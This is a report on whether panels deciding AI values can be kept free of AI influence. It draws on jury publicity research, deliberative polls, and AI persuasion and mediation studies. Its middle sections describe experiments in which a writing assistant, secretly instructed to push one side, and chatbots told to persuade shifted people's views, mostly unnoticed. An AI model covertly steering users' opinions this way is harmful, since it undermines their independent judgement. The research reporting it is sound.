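The law firm Holland & Hart draws a different lesson from Kerr and Jung's experiment and advises trial lawyers to save some surprises for the end. People invited to address a panel on AI values could do the same. If a developer spoke in the morning and a critic in the afternoon, with a long discussion over lunch, the critic might have an advantage unrelated to the arguments. The organiser could vary the order between panels, or hold the main discussion after both had spoken.

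### Balanced briefings instead of a seal

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies try to improve judgement by controlling the outside information participants receive, without blocking all of it. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers a survey, studies and discusses the issues, and then answers the survey again. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes one that brought 523 Americans to Dallas in September 2019. They read briefing papers vetted by experts from both parties, talked in moderated small groups, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another.

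The two parties' supporters moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live and work in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. These changes were large for one weekend and went in the opposite direction to those in Colorado. But unlike the Colorado groups, the Dallas groups had mixed membership, moderators, briefings and experts, so the comparison does not show which of these mattered.

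In a Finnish experiment, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) assigned about 200 people to discuss immigration in either like-minded or mixed groups. All the groups had a short briefing, rules for discussion and a trained moderator. Unlike the Colorado groups, the like-minded groups did not polarise. People who began with a restrictive view became somewhat more favourable to immigration, even in groups where everyone had started with that view. This was a single experiment on one subject, but it suggests that good briefing material and a moderator can partly make up for the lack of opposing views in a group.

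Citizens' assemblies deliberate for much longer without isolating their members. An Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017, hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, and its members went home between weekends. In the assembly's vote, 64 per cent favoured allowing abortion without requiring a reason, at least early in pregnancy. In the 2018 referendum that followed, 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The similar figures suggest that the assembly's views had stayed close to the public's, though they don't prove that either vote was right.

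An open process gives members less protection from outside pressure. Campaigners could have approached the Irish members at home, and a lobby could do the same to a panel on AI values, or reach it through chatbots. Sealing the panel would stop that pressure, but it would also shut out anyone who could tell the members they had misunderstood how a model works. The organiser can invite such people to speak to the panel, as a court lets both sides call witnesses before the jury retires.

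The organiser then has to choose what to admit, and that choice can influence the panel as much as what isolation keeps out. Anti-abortion campaigners complained that the Irish assembly's list of speakers was lopsided. If an AI developer wrote the only briefing paper, isolation would make matters worse because members could not check it against anything else. One safeguard is to have people who disagree each write part of the briefing and answer one another in writing before the panel meets, and to let members call witnesses neither side proposed.

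## Influence that arrives before isolation begins

The New Zealand Law Commission observed that someone who wants to sway a jury can try to influence jurors before they deliberate, according to a summary by Canada's Steering Committee on Justice Efficiencies and Access to the Justice System. Such a person could also try before the trial begins.

Isolation stops new influence from reaching people but leaves in place the beliefs, concepts and loyalties they already have. A juror may arrive believing that the defendant has a criminal record. A member of a panel on AI values may sort every question into "helpful" and "harmful" because the chatbot she uses does. Cardinal Puzyna was loyal to the Austrian emperor when he entered the conclave of 1903, and cardinals today can settle on a candidate in the meetings held before they are isolated.

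Isolation still helps by blocking threats and late rumours. The importance of earlier influence depends on how strong it is, how long it lasts, and whether anything can remove it. Courts have dealt with these questions for decades.

### Pretrial publicity

Researchers who study pretrial publicity usually give some mock jurors news stories that make a defendant look guilty, give others neutral stories or none, and then show everyone the same trial. Nancy Steblay and colleagues pooled 44 such tests, with 5,755 participants, in a 1999 meta-analysis cited in The Jury Expert (2014), a journal for trial consultants. People who had read the damaging stories were more likely to convict, with an average correlation of 0.16. If half of all the mock jurors voted guilty, this correlation would mean that about 58 per cent of those who had read the damaging stories did so, compared with 42 per cent of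 the rest.

Hoetger and colleagues' 2022 meta-analysis of mock verdicts also found that publicity can hurt a defendant. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a Purdue University meta-analysis of 98 effects, links favourable stories to weaker perceptions of guilt. The size of the effect varied with the type of crime and with whether researchers counted individual jurors or whole juries.

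Jon Bruschke, who studies communication, thinks researchers have massively overstated the effect of pretrial publicity, according to Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*. His doubt is reasonable, because mock jurors often read stories that researchers chose for their slant, see a shortened trial, and know that nobody will go to prison.

*Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* answers part of this objection. Its participants included 115 people who had come across coverage of a real case on their own and then judged that case as it went to trial. They tended to favour whichever side the coverage had favoured, and the effect lasted through the evidence. It was about as large as the effect on people who got the stories from the researchers. But the 115 still knew their verdicts would not count.

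Interviews with 312 real jurors in New Zealand were more reassuring. Warren Young, one of the researchers, concluded that jurors can put media coverage aside, according to Scoop. Many told him that the coverage was partial and often inaccurate, which made it easier to discount. Jurors may not be good judges of their own impartiality, but their explanation is plausible, because people can discount a source if they remember getting something from it and have a reason to distrust it.

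### Which remedies work on a belief already formed

Judges often ask potential jurors whether they can set aside what they have heard about the case, and later tell them to decide only on the evidence. Both measures do little, according to Temple Law School's *Your Bias Is Rubbing Off on Me* (2019). *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions* (2024) adds that many jurors believe they can ignore publicity and many judges believe they can rehabilitate jurors who have seen it, but both are typically wrong.

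More thorough questioning may not help either. In 1992 Dexter, Cutler and Moran tried it on mock jurors. It made them see the defendant as less culpable overall, but did not reduce the difference between those who had read the damaging stories and those who had not.

Kramer, Kerr and Carroll tested three other remedies in 1990: an instruction to disregard the publicity, a delay of several days before the trial, and deliberation. They used factual publicity, which gave incriminating facts about the defendant, and emotional publicity, which aroused anger without giving evidence of guilt. The instruction did not reduce the effect of either kind, and deliberation strengthened the bias. The delay reduced the effect of the factual publicity but not that of the emotional publicity.

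Delay is therefore the most promising way to change a belief that someone already holds, but even here the evidence is mixed. In Steblay and colleagues' meta-analysis, the effect of publicity was larger in studies that left more time between the stories and the verdict. One possible reason is that people forget where they learned something before they forget the thing itself. In experiments by Christine Ruva and colleagues, mock jurors misremembered details from news stories as evidence from the trial. Jurors who make this mistake can't follow an instruction to ignore those details, because they don't know the details came from the news.

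Teaching people about bias has not removed the influence of what they read before a trial. In *Trial by Tabloid* (2022), mock jurors read about a murder case and returned an average of nine days later. Some then watched an educational video on implicit bias before seeing the trial. Those who had read stories damaging to the defendant were more likely to convict, and the video did not reduce the difference.

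Explaining why jurors should disregard something may help a little. In 2006, Steblay and colleagues pooled 48 studies of inadmissible evidence and found that jurors complied better when the judge gave a reason for excluding it. But a judge can identify the excluded document, whereas the organiser of a panel on AI values could not list everything that members had picked up from chatbots, let alone explain what was wrong with each item.

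Courts can also move a trial or excuse the jurors who know most about the case. In doing so, they look for people who never formed beliefs about the case rather than trying to change the beliefs of those who did. An organiser would do the same by recruiting people with little exposure to AI.

### What an AI system leaves behind

Experiments with AI have tested something close to isolation after exposure. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images for a made-up medical diagnosis, with suggestions from a fictitious AI system that kept making the same type of error. When the suggestions stopped, the participants continued to make that error. They had only just stopped using the system, and the task had right answers, so the result is only a rough guide to whether AI's influence on people's values would last.

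Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two groups had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good when helping one group and that it is bad when helping the other. A third group wrote without an assistant.

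In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of participants who wrote with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. These shifts are small for one person, but a change of ten percentage points would decide many votes. No later survey tested whether the change lasted.

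Most of Jakesch and colleagues' participants did not notice the assistant's influence. Even among those whose views it contradicted, only 30 per cent said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, and only 15 per cent thought it lacked expertise. The New Zealand jurors could discount newspapers because they distrusted them, but these participants mostly trusted the assistant.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger experiment with 2,582 participants, again found that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Warning people that the assistant was biased did not reduce the change, whether the warning came before or after they wrote. Telling jurors to disregard publicity similarly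 fails.

A chatbot that openly argues for a position can move people further. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was human.

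The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the policies and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

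The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and message length, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims.

These figures do not measure the influence of ordinary chatbot use, because the researchers told the systems to persuade and paid people to take part. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe does not get arguments about immigration. But regular users have many conversations rather than one, and chatbots can influence them without anyone intending it.

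### How long persuasion lasts

In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had discussed politics with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the original persuasive effect remained.

The 2026 study had a longer follow-up, in which 2,782 participants rated the policies again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, with a median of 10. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14 per cent of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment on giving to charity, AI increased donations over a control group by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable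 effect on a new donation.

Most, but not all, of the persuasion therefore wore off. Some effects may last longer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that a conversation with an AI system reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average, with no sign of fading after two months. The effects of repeated conversations are harder to judge because these follow-ups did not test whether they accumulate.

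### When everyone consults the same system

Earlier influence would damage a group's judgement less if it pushed members in different directions, because some of the errors would cancel out. Qiu and colleagues modelled how an AI adviser and its users strengthen one another's beliefs, and they predict instead that people who consult the same system will become more alike. They call this the lock-in hypothesis.

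Laboratory evidence supports one part of this loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. When the system disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Working with a biased system also made their own judgements more biased.

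Qiu and colleagues simulated the whole loop with 100 copies of a small language model. Each copy played a person with an opinion on a question from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, another copy summarized all the opinions for the group, and the simulated people updated their views. On all four questions tested, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. The simulation shows how such a loop could work, but language models may be much easier to sway than people.

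Qiu and colleagues also analysed 837,989 real conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,062 users of a website, collected over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. A feedback loop could produce that pattern if the new versions had learned from recent users.

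Other results were less clear. Over the whole period, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of variety, but the loss was statistically significant in only two. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and acknowledge that something else may have changed on the same dates. People's values may also stay varied even if the subjects they raise with a chatbot become less varied.

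If the hypothesis is even partly right, running several separate panels is a weaker safeguard. Separate panels help when each makes different mistakes. If the same system has influenced most members of every panel, the panels may agree for that reason, and keeping them apart will not reveal it.

### Twelve people drawn at random

Even a modest earlier influence can make a large difference to a panel. Suppose that 45 per cent of a population favours some view about how AI systems should behave, and an organiser draws twelve people at random. The chance that at least seven of them favour it is

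Σ C(12, k) × 0.45^k × 0.55^(12 − k), summed over k from 7 to 12

which comes to 26 per cent. Now suppose that chatbots have raised support in the population to 55 per cent, a change of the same size as the one that Jakesch and colleagues found. The chance becomes 53 per cent. Nobody has contacted the members in the room, and a guard at the door would have nothing to report. The difference matters because the side with a majority on the first ballot usually wins.

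A larger panel makes this worse. With 101 members, the chance that a majority favours the view rises from 16 per cent to 84 per cent. Random selection helps make a panel representative of the population, so the panel also reflects any influence that has already changed the population's views.

It helps that the effect of earlier influence fades over time. The table below assumes that all the influence stopped at the same time, and that 40 per cent of its effect remains after one month and 14 per cent after ten months, close to the results of the two follow-up studies. The figure for two weeks assumes that the effect shrinks at a constant rate during the first month.

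| When the influence stopped | Share of effect left | Support in the population | Chance of at least seven in twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the panel meets | 100% | 55% | 53% |
| Two weeks earlier | 66% | 51.6% | 43% |
| One month earlier | 40% | 49% | 36% |
| Ten months earlier | 14% | 46.4% | 29% |
| There was no influence | 0% | 45% | 26% |

A panel that spent its first two weeks in isolation before voting would still have a 43 per cent chance of starting with a majority for the view. The chance would fall to 27 per cent, within a point of what it would have been without any influence, only when 4 per cent of the effect remained. Between the first month and the tenth, the effect halved about every six months. At that rate, isolation would have to last about 21 months. The effect faded much faster in the first month than afterwards, so if the fading keeps slowing down, 21 months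 would be too short.

These numbers are rough because the two follow-ups used different models and instructions, and measured average agreement rather than the share of people in favour. But under any plausible adjustment, a weekend or a fortnight would be too short for most of the effect to fade.

An organiser could ask members to avoid chatbots for several months before they meet, without housing them in a hotel, because the influence of earlier conversations fades with time if new ones do not renew it. This would be isolation by instruction, which is difficult to enforce, and it would be hardest on people who use chatbots at work.

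### Whether discussion exposes borrowed opinions

Discussion might remove earlier influence more quickly than time does. Someone who picked up an opinion without much thought may struggle to defend it when another member asks for reasons, and may then drop it. If so, the source of members' first opinions would matter less.

In the best available test, Ruva and Coy had 96 mock juries consider the real case of a babysitter accused of murdering a nine-month-old boy. Some jurors had read stories hostile to the defendant, some had read stories hostile to the prosecution, and some had read neither. On some juries, everyone had read the same kind of story, while other juries were mixed.

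Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* reports that jurors who had read stories against the defendant became less likely to vote guilty after deliberating. Their votes then no longer differed significantly from those of jurors who had read stories against neither side. Deliberation did not remove the bias of jurors who had read stories against the prosecution. Every jury made up entirely of these jurors acquitted the defendant, the University of South Florida reports. On mixed juries, they passed their bias on to people who had read nothing about the case.

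One explanation is that a juror who wants to acquit in a criminal trial needs to raise only a reasonable doubt. Discussion may therefore weaken a bias towards guilt and strengthen a bias towards innocence, regardless of which bias is mistaken. A panel on AI values has no such rule, so it is hard to predict which opinions picked up before isolation would survive deliberation. Kramer, Kerr and Carroll's experiment is even more discouraging, because deliberation strengthened a bias against the defendant.

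Opinions that come from a chatbot may also be unusually easy to defend. In the 2026 persuasion study, AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A member who remembered even a few of them could be the best-prepared person in the room. Asking for reasons would then reflect badly on members who had thought for themselves but had less to say. Other members might not catch false claims either, because people in the study were poor at recognizing them when a persuader made them.

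Discussion works best when at least one member has reason to disagree. If the same influence has reached nearly all of them, they may find the resulting views too obvious to need defending. Critics could brief members on the opposing case, but only on points where the organiser suspected influence.

An organiser could test the reply by repeating Ruva and Coy's experiment with a chatbot instead of news stories. A month before a practice session, half of the groups would talk to a chatbot that argued for one side of a question, and the other half would talk to one about something unrelated. Everyone would vote privately before and after the discussion. If the two sets of groups voted differently before the discussion but alike after it, discussion would have removed the influence. If the difference was just as large afterwards, the organiser would know not to rely on discussion when the real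 panel met.

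## What "AI-free" could mean in practice

An organiser who wants a panel on AI values to work without AI has to decide how much AI to keep out. Taking phones away during the discussion would not be enough if a chatbot had summarised the last session or advised half the members for two years. The table lists four possible rules, each adding to those above it.

| Rule | What someone must check | Who could check it | What would go unnoticed |
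|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in the room | Phones, laptops and anything members wear | Staff at the door, tested by an outside inspector | A member who asks a chatbot at home that night |
| No AI in the evidence | How authors, translators and experts prepared their material | An editor who works for neither the organiser nor a developer | An AI draft that its author reworded and did not declare |
| No AI in running the process | Recruitment, the wording of questions, notes and summaries | An auditor with access to the working files | A facilitator who tried the questions out on a chatbot first |
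| No members with much past AI use | What volunteers report about their habits | The recruiter | Use that people forget or hide, and AI text they read without knowing it |

The checks get weaker towards the bottom. Staff can find a phone in a bag and an auditor can read emails, but a recruiter mostly has to take people's word about what they did last year.

### Glasses, translations and expert witnesses

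Some hearing aids use a small neural network to separate speech from background noise. A ban on all AI would stop a member who needs one from following the discussion. The device helps her hear the others without changing what they say, so a sensible rule would allow it. Many hearing aids can also play sound from a phone, so her phone should stay outside with everyone else's. Smart glasses are different, because some contain an assistant that can answer questions about whatever the wearer is looking at. The organiser can ask members to wear ordinary glasses instead, but should do so in the invitation, since a member may own no other pair with the right prescription. Checking the glasses of a hundred panel members should be manageable, since South Korea's exam supervisors inspected those of half a million candidates.

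A workable principle is to allow tools that pass on what people say and ban tools that add to it. Machine translation is hard to classify. If an English briefing asks whether an AI system should be "fair", a German version could use *gerecht*, which is closer to "just", or *fair*, a borrowing from English that suggests playing by the rules. A human translator faces the same choice, but the organiser can ask her why she made it. If every panel uses the same translation system, they all get the same word. One answer is to have a machine write the first draft and a bilingual editor check every word that expresses a value.

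Banning machine translation completely would be hardest on speakers of languages with few professional translators. These are often languages that AI handles badly anyway. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that a team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, struggled to transcribe group discussions in languages such as Tagalog and Hiligaynon because speech recognition tools performed poorly.

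It is even harder to keep AI out of expert evidence. Suppose a specialist in palliative care speaks to the panel without notes, having asked an AI system to find and summarise the research. The system would have determined which studies she knows about, even if she chose every word herself, and nobody could tell this from listening to her. An editor could not expect to spot AI in a written briefing either, since markers at the University of Reading missed nearly all the AI-written exam answers they were given.

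The organiser could require experts to declare how they searched for sources, and pay a second researcher to search by hand for any they missed. But the second researcher would still use a search engine that ranks results by machine learning, and some of the studies would have been produced with AI help. No briefing could meet a rule that banned any use of AI in producing or finding its evidence. A realistic rule would require a named person to have read every source and to answer for every claim. The second search would still be worth paying for, because AI could affect what the briefing leaves out.

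### Where AI entered real exercises

Running the process without AI would be a bigger change from current practice. The companies that consult the public have used AI, or something close to it, to ask questions, group participants and sort answers.

People did most of the work in the 2023 exercise that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers gave them 21 example statements, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. People also removed unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and reworded the rest as principles for training.

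Software decided which statements counted as agreed. It placed participants who voted alike close together on a map and divided the map into two opinion groups, A and B. Each statement then got a score:

score = (share of group A that agreed) × (share of group B that agreed)

The organisers took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. A statement that everyone in group A and 70 per cent of group B agreed with would have scored 0.70 and been excluded. Because group A was nearly twice the size of group B, almost 90 per cent of all participants would have agreed with that statement. It would have passed easily if the software had found only one group.

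Whether this breaks a ban on AI depends on what the ban is for. The score protects minorities from being outvoted, which is a value judgement, but the organisers made it openly when they chose the formula. The statistical methods are decades old, and Anthropic published the data and calculations, so a sceptic can repeat the analysis. Checking a language model's summary of 1,127 statements would mean reading all of them. An organiser could reasonably allow calculations that outsiders can repeat but ban summaries they would have to take on trust.

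(Participants in this exercise worked online, so even the simplest rule, no AI in the room, would have been almost impossible to enforce. Someone could have asked a chatbot for a good principle and pasted it in.)

Teams funded by OpenAI's grant programme used AI more freely. In 2023 the company gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and nearly all of them used AI, for example to transcribe speech, combine data or talk to participants. One team had a chatbot present scenarios to people and produce "value cards" for them to review. Another combined AI-generated policy clauses with human steps, such as selection by experts and a final vote, and found that the public saw the mixture as trustworthy and legitimate. According to OpenAI, some participants were nervous about AI writing policy and wanted to know when and how a process used it. Telling participants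 this is easier than keeping AI out of the process.

In OpenAI's 2025 consultation, both the prompts and the answers were synthetic, so AI supplied nearly everything that participants reacted to. A model also ranked the answers by the company's Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with participants' judgments about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI warns that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model's interpretation of the Spec, and that another model might interpret it differently. The company did not ask participants afterwards whether the resulting proposals matched what they meant. In one conversation it describes, a researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this.

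A follow-up that reused the synthetic prompts gave people slightly more room. Participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. OpenAI explains that other participants never saw these additions, so only the person who added a criterion rated it. An added criterion therefore could not win the support of hundreds of people, as one person's idea could on Polis.

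AI's role was largest in a set of interviews from December 2025. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes how an AI interviewer asked Claude users about their hopes and fears. According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, 80,508 people answered in 70 languages over seven days, and Claude classified what they most wanted from AI. Anthropic says that such interviews help shape how it builds Claude. Nobody presented this as deliberation, since the respondents never spoke to one another. But an AI system questioned its own users, sorted their replies and may change as a result, so it is hard to know how much of the findings came from the people.

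### Finding people who have not used AI

Screening questions should ask what people used AI for as well as how often. Suppose a volunteer rarely uses AI but discussed the panel's exact question with a chatbot last week. She breaks no rule about the room, the evidence or the staff, and she might pass a test of past AI use that only counts hours. Yet that one conversation probably matters more than years of asking for recipes, because in the persuasion experiments much of the effect remained after a month.

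If a volunteer admits that she has already asked a chatbot about the topic, the organiser could move her to a panel that meets some months later. Rejecting her outright would teach the next volunteer to keep quiet, as some jurors do. The organiser may have caused the problem by naming the topic in the invitation, which gives people something to ask a chatbot about. Withholding the topic until members arrive would prevent that, but they would have to agree to take part without knowing what they would discuss.

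Whether an organiser can find enough unexposed people depends on how it defines exposure. About half of Americans have now used a chatbot. In late 2025, only about 6 per cent used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives, according to a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans (Anthropic, 2026). If one person in twenty accepts an invitation, filling a panel of 100 takes about 2,000 invitations without screening, about 2,130 if the organiser turns away that 6 per cent, and about 4,000 if it turns away everyone who has ever used a chatbot. Even 4,000 invitations are affordable for now, but the share of people who have used a chatbot is rising, and at the pace of the last two years it would reach three-quarters by 2029. People who have never used a chatbot also read AI-written posts and search summaries, so nobody who uses the internet is completely unexposed.

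These people would not be quite typical. In the same survey, 70 per cent of people who did not use AI at all worried that it would cost jobs, compared with 64 per cent of Americans overall and 54 per cent of people who used it daily at work. Similarly, 62 per cent of people who never used AI at work feared that people will come to depend on it to think for them, compared with 56 per cent of Americans overall and 46 per cent of daily users at work. A panel of non-users would therefore be more worried than the public, but closer to the public's view than a panel of daily users would be.

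People who use AI daily for both work and personal life are more often young, male, urban, employed and college-educated. If they are excluded, the organiser can use quotas to restore the panel's balance on all of these traits, but a student who has never tried a chatbot will still be atypical of students. Anthropic suspects that heavy users worry less mainly because early adopters have a different outlook, rather than because using AI changed them. If so, excluding heavy users removes people with that outlook as well as the influence of AI. Heavy users also trust AI companies more than the public does and are much less likely to want development slowed, although their views on what government should regulate are almost the same as everyone else's.

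Anthropic develops AI and has an interest in how people see it, and its survey reached only people online. OpenAI's grant teams found that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, so inviting people by post would probably produce a more sceptical panel, even without any rule about past AI use.

Anthropic's 2023 exercise screened in the opposite direction, accepting only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, some participants submitted irrelevant statements, and other attempts to explain the subject did not solve the problem. Anthropic's example includes the words "I don't know if you're going on vacation but you know I", which reads like someone tapping their phone's suggested words. That person may have been bored rather than confused. A panel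 that meets in person, with time for explanation, might manage well with members who know little about AI. Reading news about chatbots is also different from using them, so some people could pass both Anthropic's filter and a rule against past use.

### Isolated reflection on paper

Some thinkers have imagined far stricter isolation than any panel could achieve. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to define a goal for a powerful AI system without listing any values. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI system a way to find out what is good instead of telling it what is good.

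*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) explains how to define an AI system's goal using a mathematical model of one person's brain. The definition specifies an environment in which the modeled brain can think about the good for centuries, and the goal is whatever it concludes. Nobody has to run this simulation for the goal to be precise, just as the number of primes below 2^(2^100) is an exact number even though nobody can work it out. The AI system could only estimate its goal.

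The same essay objects that setting up the model still requires value judgements. Someone must choose whose brain to model, in what surroundings and for how long, and whether the model gets hungry. Hungry people reason badly, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but knowing what hunger feels like may be part of why people care about those who suffer. Christiano did not think his definition was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

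Even here, a model of someone's brain made today would include whatever they had absorbed from chatbots. In centuries alone, they might examine those ideas or only build on them. Christiano's imagined thinker also has powerful computers, and could presumably build an AI system unless the rules of the environment forbade it.

In a later essay Christiano turned from a single thinker to whole societies. He distinguished deliberation, in which people work out what they want and settle their disagreements, from competition, such as making money, running campaigns and fighting wars. He wanted the results of deliberation not to depend on competition. Pausing all competition while people think would be extremely hard, so he suggested that people could let AI systems they trust compete for them and keep them safe while they deliberate. This plan uses AI, which could itself put pressure on the deliberators,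 to protect them from outside pressure. It works only if the AI systems are trustworthy, which a panel on AI values would be trying to help bring about.

Christiano was least confident about persuasion. People need one another's arguments to think well, but the same conversations let them manipulate one another. They could deliberate separately, but might then find it hard to trust each other when they met again. He also worried that isolation would remove a check on bad reasoning. A community with bad habits of reasoning normally loses out to others, which may force it to notice its mistakes. If nothing outside can affect it, it can go on making them.

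In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord describes a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take time to work out what future it wanted before doing anything irreversible. People could deliberate without being isolated, but everyone would have to hold off on irreversible actions, and one government or company that refused could undermine the process for the rest. The long reflection also offers little help to a developer that has to decide how next year's model should answer a dying patient.

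As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for deliberating about AI values without AI, with rules on devices, evidence, staff and recruitment. The closest models are older citizens' assemblies, such as the Irish one on abortion, which met before chatbots were common and so didn't need to ban them.

An organiser could start from that format and keep AI out of the room, the briefings and the summaries, while publishing a list of exceptions such as hearing aids and translation software. The organiser could still admit people who have used AI before, record how much each member has used it and for what, and then compare their first ballots. If heavy users voted differently from the others, that would not prove that AI had changed their minds, since they may have been different to begin with. But the organiser could not detect such a difference on a panel without heavy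 users.

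## What deliberators lose without AI help

An organiser who keeps AI out of a panel loses whatever help it would have provided, and can estimate that loss by comparing panels with and without AI help. Researchers at Google DeepMind have run similar experiments, and the earlier results look considerably better for AI than the later ones.

### The Habermas Machine

The earlier experiments tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. It was named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues put people in groups of about five whose members never talked directly. Each group spent about 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

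1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model read all the opinions and drafted 16 possible group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, going by what that member had written.
4. The system counted the predicted rankings like ballots in an election, using a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. It repeated steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
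5. The members ranked these winners themselves, and each privately criticised the one that came top.
6. The system drafted new statements from the opinions, the top statement and the criticisms. The members voted again, then chose between the first statement and the revised one.

The second model learned from rankings by earlier participants. For each member it gives a draft a score, r, and the probability that the member prefers draft a to draft b is

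P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If one draft scores a point higher than another, the predicted chance that the member will prefer it is 73 per cent. The whole system therefore searches for a text that members will approve of. It does not check facts, so a group with ill-informed opinions may get an ill-informed statement.

5,734 people in the UK took part, many of them only to provide training data. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one person in each at random to write statements, with some training and the promise of a bonus. The others preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. These mediators were not professionals, and the comparison left out the round of criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings of how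 fairly the two summarised the group's opinions did not differ significantly.

Groups also agreed more after discussion. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and a unanimous one scores 100. The average rose by about 8 points. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the gain equals roughly one such switch for every five discussions. Agreement did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. However, views also converged in the rounds where members preferred the human mediator's statement, so a panel without AI might get much of the same benefit from a human mediator.

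These results come from data collected in 2023 with a model that is now several generations old. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in live conversation in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss by text how to divide money between three charities, and their decisions determined how the researchers gave away $7,200. In the larger of two studies, 675 people each did one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that mainly summarised, and one with an AI that watched for problems such as agreeing too early.

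Neither AI facilitator significantly increased agreement, though the median score after the first discussion was already 91 out of 100, which left little room for improvement. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. Yet messages were no more evenly spread among members than before, and members wrote slightly fewer, 14 per round instead of 15. A panel's own opinion would therefore be a poor measure of whether the AI helped.

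### Scale, fairness and access

The political scientist James Fishkin has described how hard it is to combine broad participation, careful discussion and an equal voice for everyone. A referendum counts everyone equally but need not involve discussion, while a citizens' assembly allows careful discussion but leaves out nearly the whole population. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and Evans (2026) start from this problem and think AI could ease it. For example, a thousand people could sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten. An AI mediator would look for common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. People could inspect the statements produced at every level.

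Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, write that adding a participant to an AI-assisted deliberation takes only some extra computing, whereas trained facilitators are expensive. But participants' time also limits scale. They still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out.

The scale that AI allows matters much less to a panel of 100 people than to an organiser consulting 50,000. The panel would make only 20 groups of five, and a human mediator needs several minutes to write a statement, so a few mediators could serve all of them.

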